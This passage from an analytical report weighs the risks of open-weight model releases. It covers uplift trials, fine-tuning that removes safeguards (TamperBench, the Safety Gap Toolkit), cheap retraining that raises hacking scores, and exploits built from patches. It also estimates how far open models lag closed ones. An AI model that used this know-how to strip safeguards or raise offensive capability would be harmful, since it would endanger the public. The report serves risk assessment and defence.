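| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The AI group got further on average, and a larger share of its participants completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

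The trial's result supports OpenAI's judgment about gpt-oss in biology. The participants could use o3, and the retrained gpt-oss had scored at or below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests. If o3 and its rivals gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss would probably not have given them much more. The trial also suggests that high scores on biology questions overstate how useful a model is to novices.

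But nobody in the trial used an open-weight model, or one retrained for hazardous biology. Trained biologists might also have got more out of the models, because they can recognise a wrong answer. The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

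The result is also becoming outdated. The research group Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.3 on its general capability index and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a model as strong as Muse Spark Open.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller experiment with newer models. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group without AI, and the outlier is hard to dismiss because one successful person may be enough for an attack.

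### What outsiders achieved by modifying models

Safeguards have proved as fragile as the developers feared. *TamperBench* (2026) modified 21 open-weight models in a range of ways and found that current defences largely failed.

Removing safeguards matters more for larger models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. They used a simple measure:

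$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

One way to score a model's danger is to multiply its accuracy, the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, by its compliance, how far it goes along with openly dangerous requests. Suppose a large model has 80% accuracy and a small one 40%, and both comply 10% of the time as shipped and 90% once their safeguards are removed. The large model's score rises from 8% to 72%, and the small one's from 4% to 36%. Dombrowski and colleagues found that in real models, too, the gap between a model's scores before and after removal widened with size. Meta's published tests of Llama 4 did not measure this gap. But the measure mostly captures knowledge the model already had, so it can't show whether training could add dangerous skills.

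Some studies of hacking do measure added skill. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an AI agent's score on InterCode CTF by more than 40% with eight hours of H100 time, about $16 at $2 an hour. Google had used challenges from the same set to test Gemma 2, which solved 34 of 76. A 40% gain would take Gemma 2 to about 48, well short of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 62. Nobody has shown that Gemma 2 would gain that much, but a test that leaves out such cheap improvements could understate the risk considerably.

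Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CT0*, trained a small open Qwen model for security work. The training took about 314 hours on workstation graphics chips, or roughly $630 at the same hourly price, and raised the model's success rate on parts of capture-the-flag challenges from 7.6% to 21.1%. A small Gemma 4 model scored 12.7% without such training, so it may also have room to improve.

These gains look much larger than the few points OpenAI got from training gpt-oss to hack, but they don't contradict OpenAI's result. Small models start from a low base, whereas gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Solving more practice challenges is also much easier than breaking into a well-defended company.

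No outside group appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's test on gpt-oss with a comparable budget. The prediction that retraining could not bring gpt-oss to the High level therefore still stands, but mostly because nobody has publicly tried hard to disprove it.

### Did the releases add much?

For gpt-oss, the evidence supports the claim that similar models were already public. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 140.8 on its general index. Two open models released shortly before it score higher, DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 142.2 and a large Qwen 3 model at 145.8. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain, but gpt-oss was clearly not far ahead of them. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points above gpt-oss-120b. An attacker with enough hardware would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss, although it still appeals to someone with a single data-centre chip.

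This measures general ability, which is only a rough guide to danger. The result is consistent with OpenAI's pre-release finding that existing open models matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests.

### How far behind are open models?

Two government bodies have measured the lag between open and closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI has also made several estimates, collected in *Open-weight models*.

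| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The answer depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so the longer figure may be more accurate. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

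A lag of months between closed and open models weakens any argument for release that depends on staying below the frontier, because the lag only delays the danger. If closed models reach a dangerous level in January, a company that always publishes weights six months behind them will publish a dangerous model in July while still following its policy.

The delay still has value if defenders use it. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare. Z.ai tried to use such a window with GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's hacking index. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, the company let vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights.

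Many software flaws can be fixed in a few months, but the fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Biological defences take longer to build. The lag in biology may also be different, because the government estimates cover only general ability and hacking.

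If Epoch's latest figure holds, an open model would match Astra's hacking ability around March or April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in closed ones, but there are signs that they are following. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released closed models. The network had no active defenders, but a year earlier gpt-oss had failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks.

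### What is known about misuse

People have misused open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found open models retrained for malicious tasks. They do not link either example to gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama, and neither is the kind of catastrophe the developers' thresholds cover.

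Criminals and militants also use closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI models to plan attacks. This may be because attackers prefer convenient products to models they must run themselves, but such reports are a poor guide to how often people misuse open models.

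A company that hosts a model may see requests that misuse it and disclose them, but if someone misuses gpt-oss on their own machine, investigators may never learn that a model was involved. If attackers had used local copies in five serious incidents, and investigators had a 10% chance of tracing each one to the model, there would be a 59% chance that none had been traced. If the chance of tracing each incident were 60%, as it might be for a hosted model, the chance that none had been traced would be 1%.

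Open models can also contribute to incidents that look like misuse of closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models.

The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. If gpt-oss had created a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would have been a 98.7% chance of seeing none in its first 16 months. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 99.9%. We can hardly tell from experience so far which of these risks is closer to the truth, although one is ten times the other.

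### Why an old test becomes less reliable

A safety test reflects the training methods available at the time, and those methods improve. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before it was common to train models to reason at length. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training the smallest Llama 3.1 model this way about a year and a half later. Reinforcement learning raised its score on one test of security analysis from 39.4% to 49.1%. The gain shows that an old model can still improve, although the test covers work that defenders do.

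Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer. Filtering the training data may therefore protect less as better search tools help models find such documents themselves.

Newer models can also be used to improve older ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma 2 models became more capable in hazardous chemistry when fine-tuned on a stronger closed model's outputs. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not cover such combinations, and the closed models available to an attacker have improved considerably since then.

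The ageing of a released model matters less if attackers can switch to a better open model. Few people would spend months improving gpt-oss when they could download Kimi K3. This reduces the concern about any single old release, but not about the accumulation of releases. Small models are a partial exception, because many more people can afford to run and retrain them.

Wei and colleagues argue that assessments of hacking risk should account for how attackers can keep improving an agent. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever training methods, tools or agent abilities change materially, and acknowledge that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. None of the three developers appears to have published such a retest of an older open model. OpenAI could fairly easily repeat its retraining of gpt-oss with current methods and the same hypothetical budget to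 find out how much of its original safety margin is left. If the result were bad, it could not recall the weights, but it could warn defenders.
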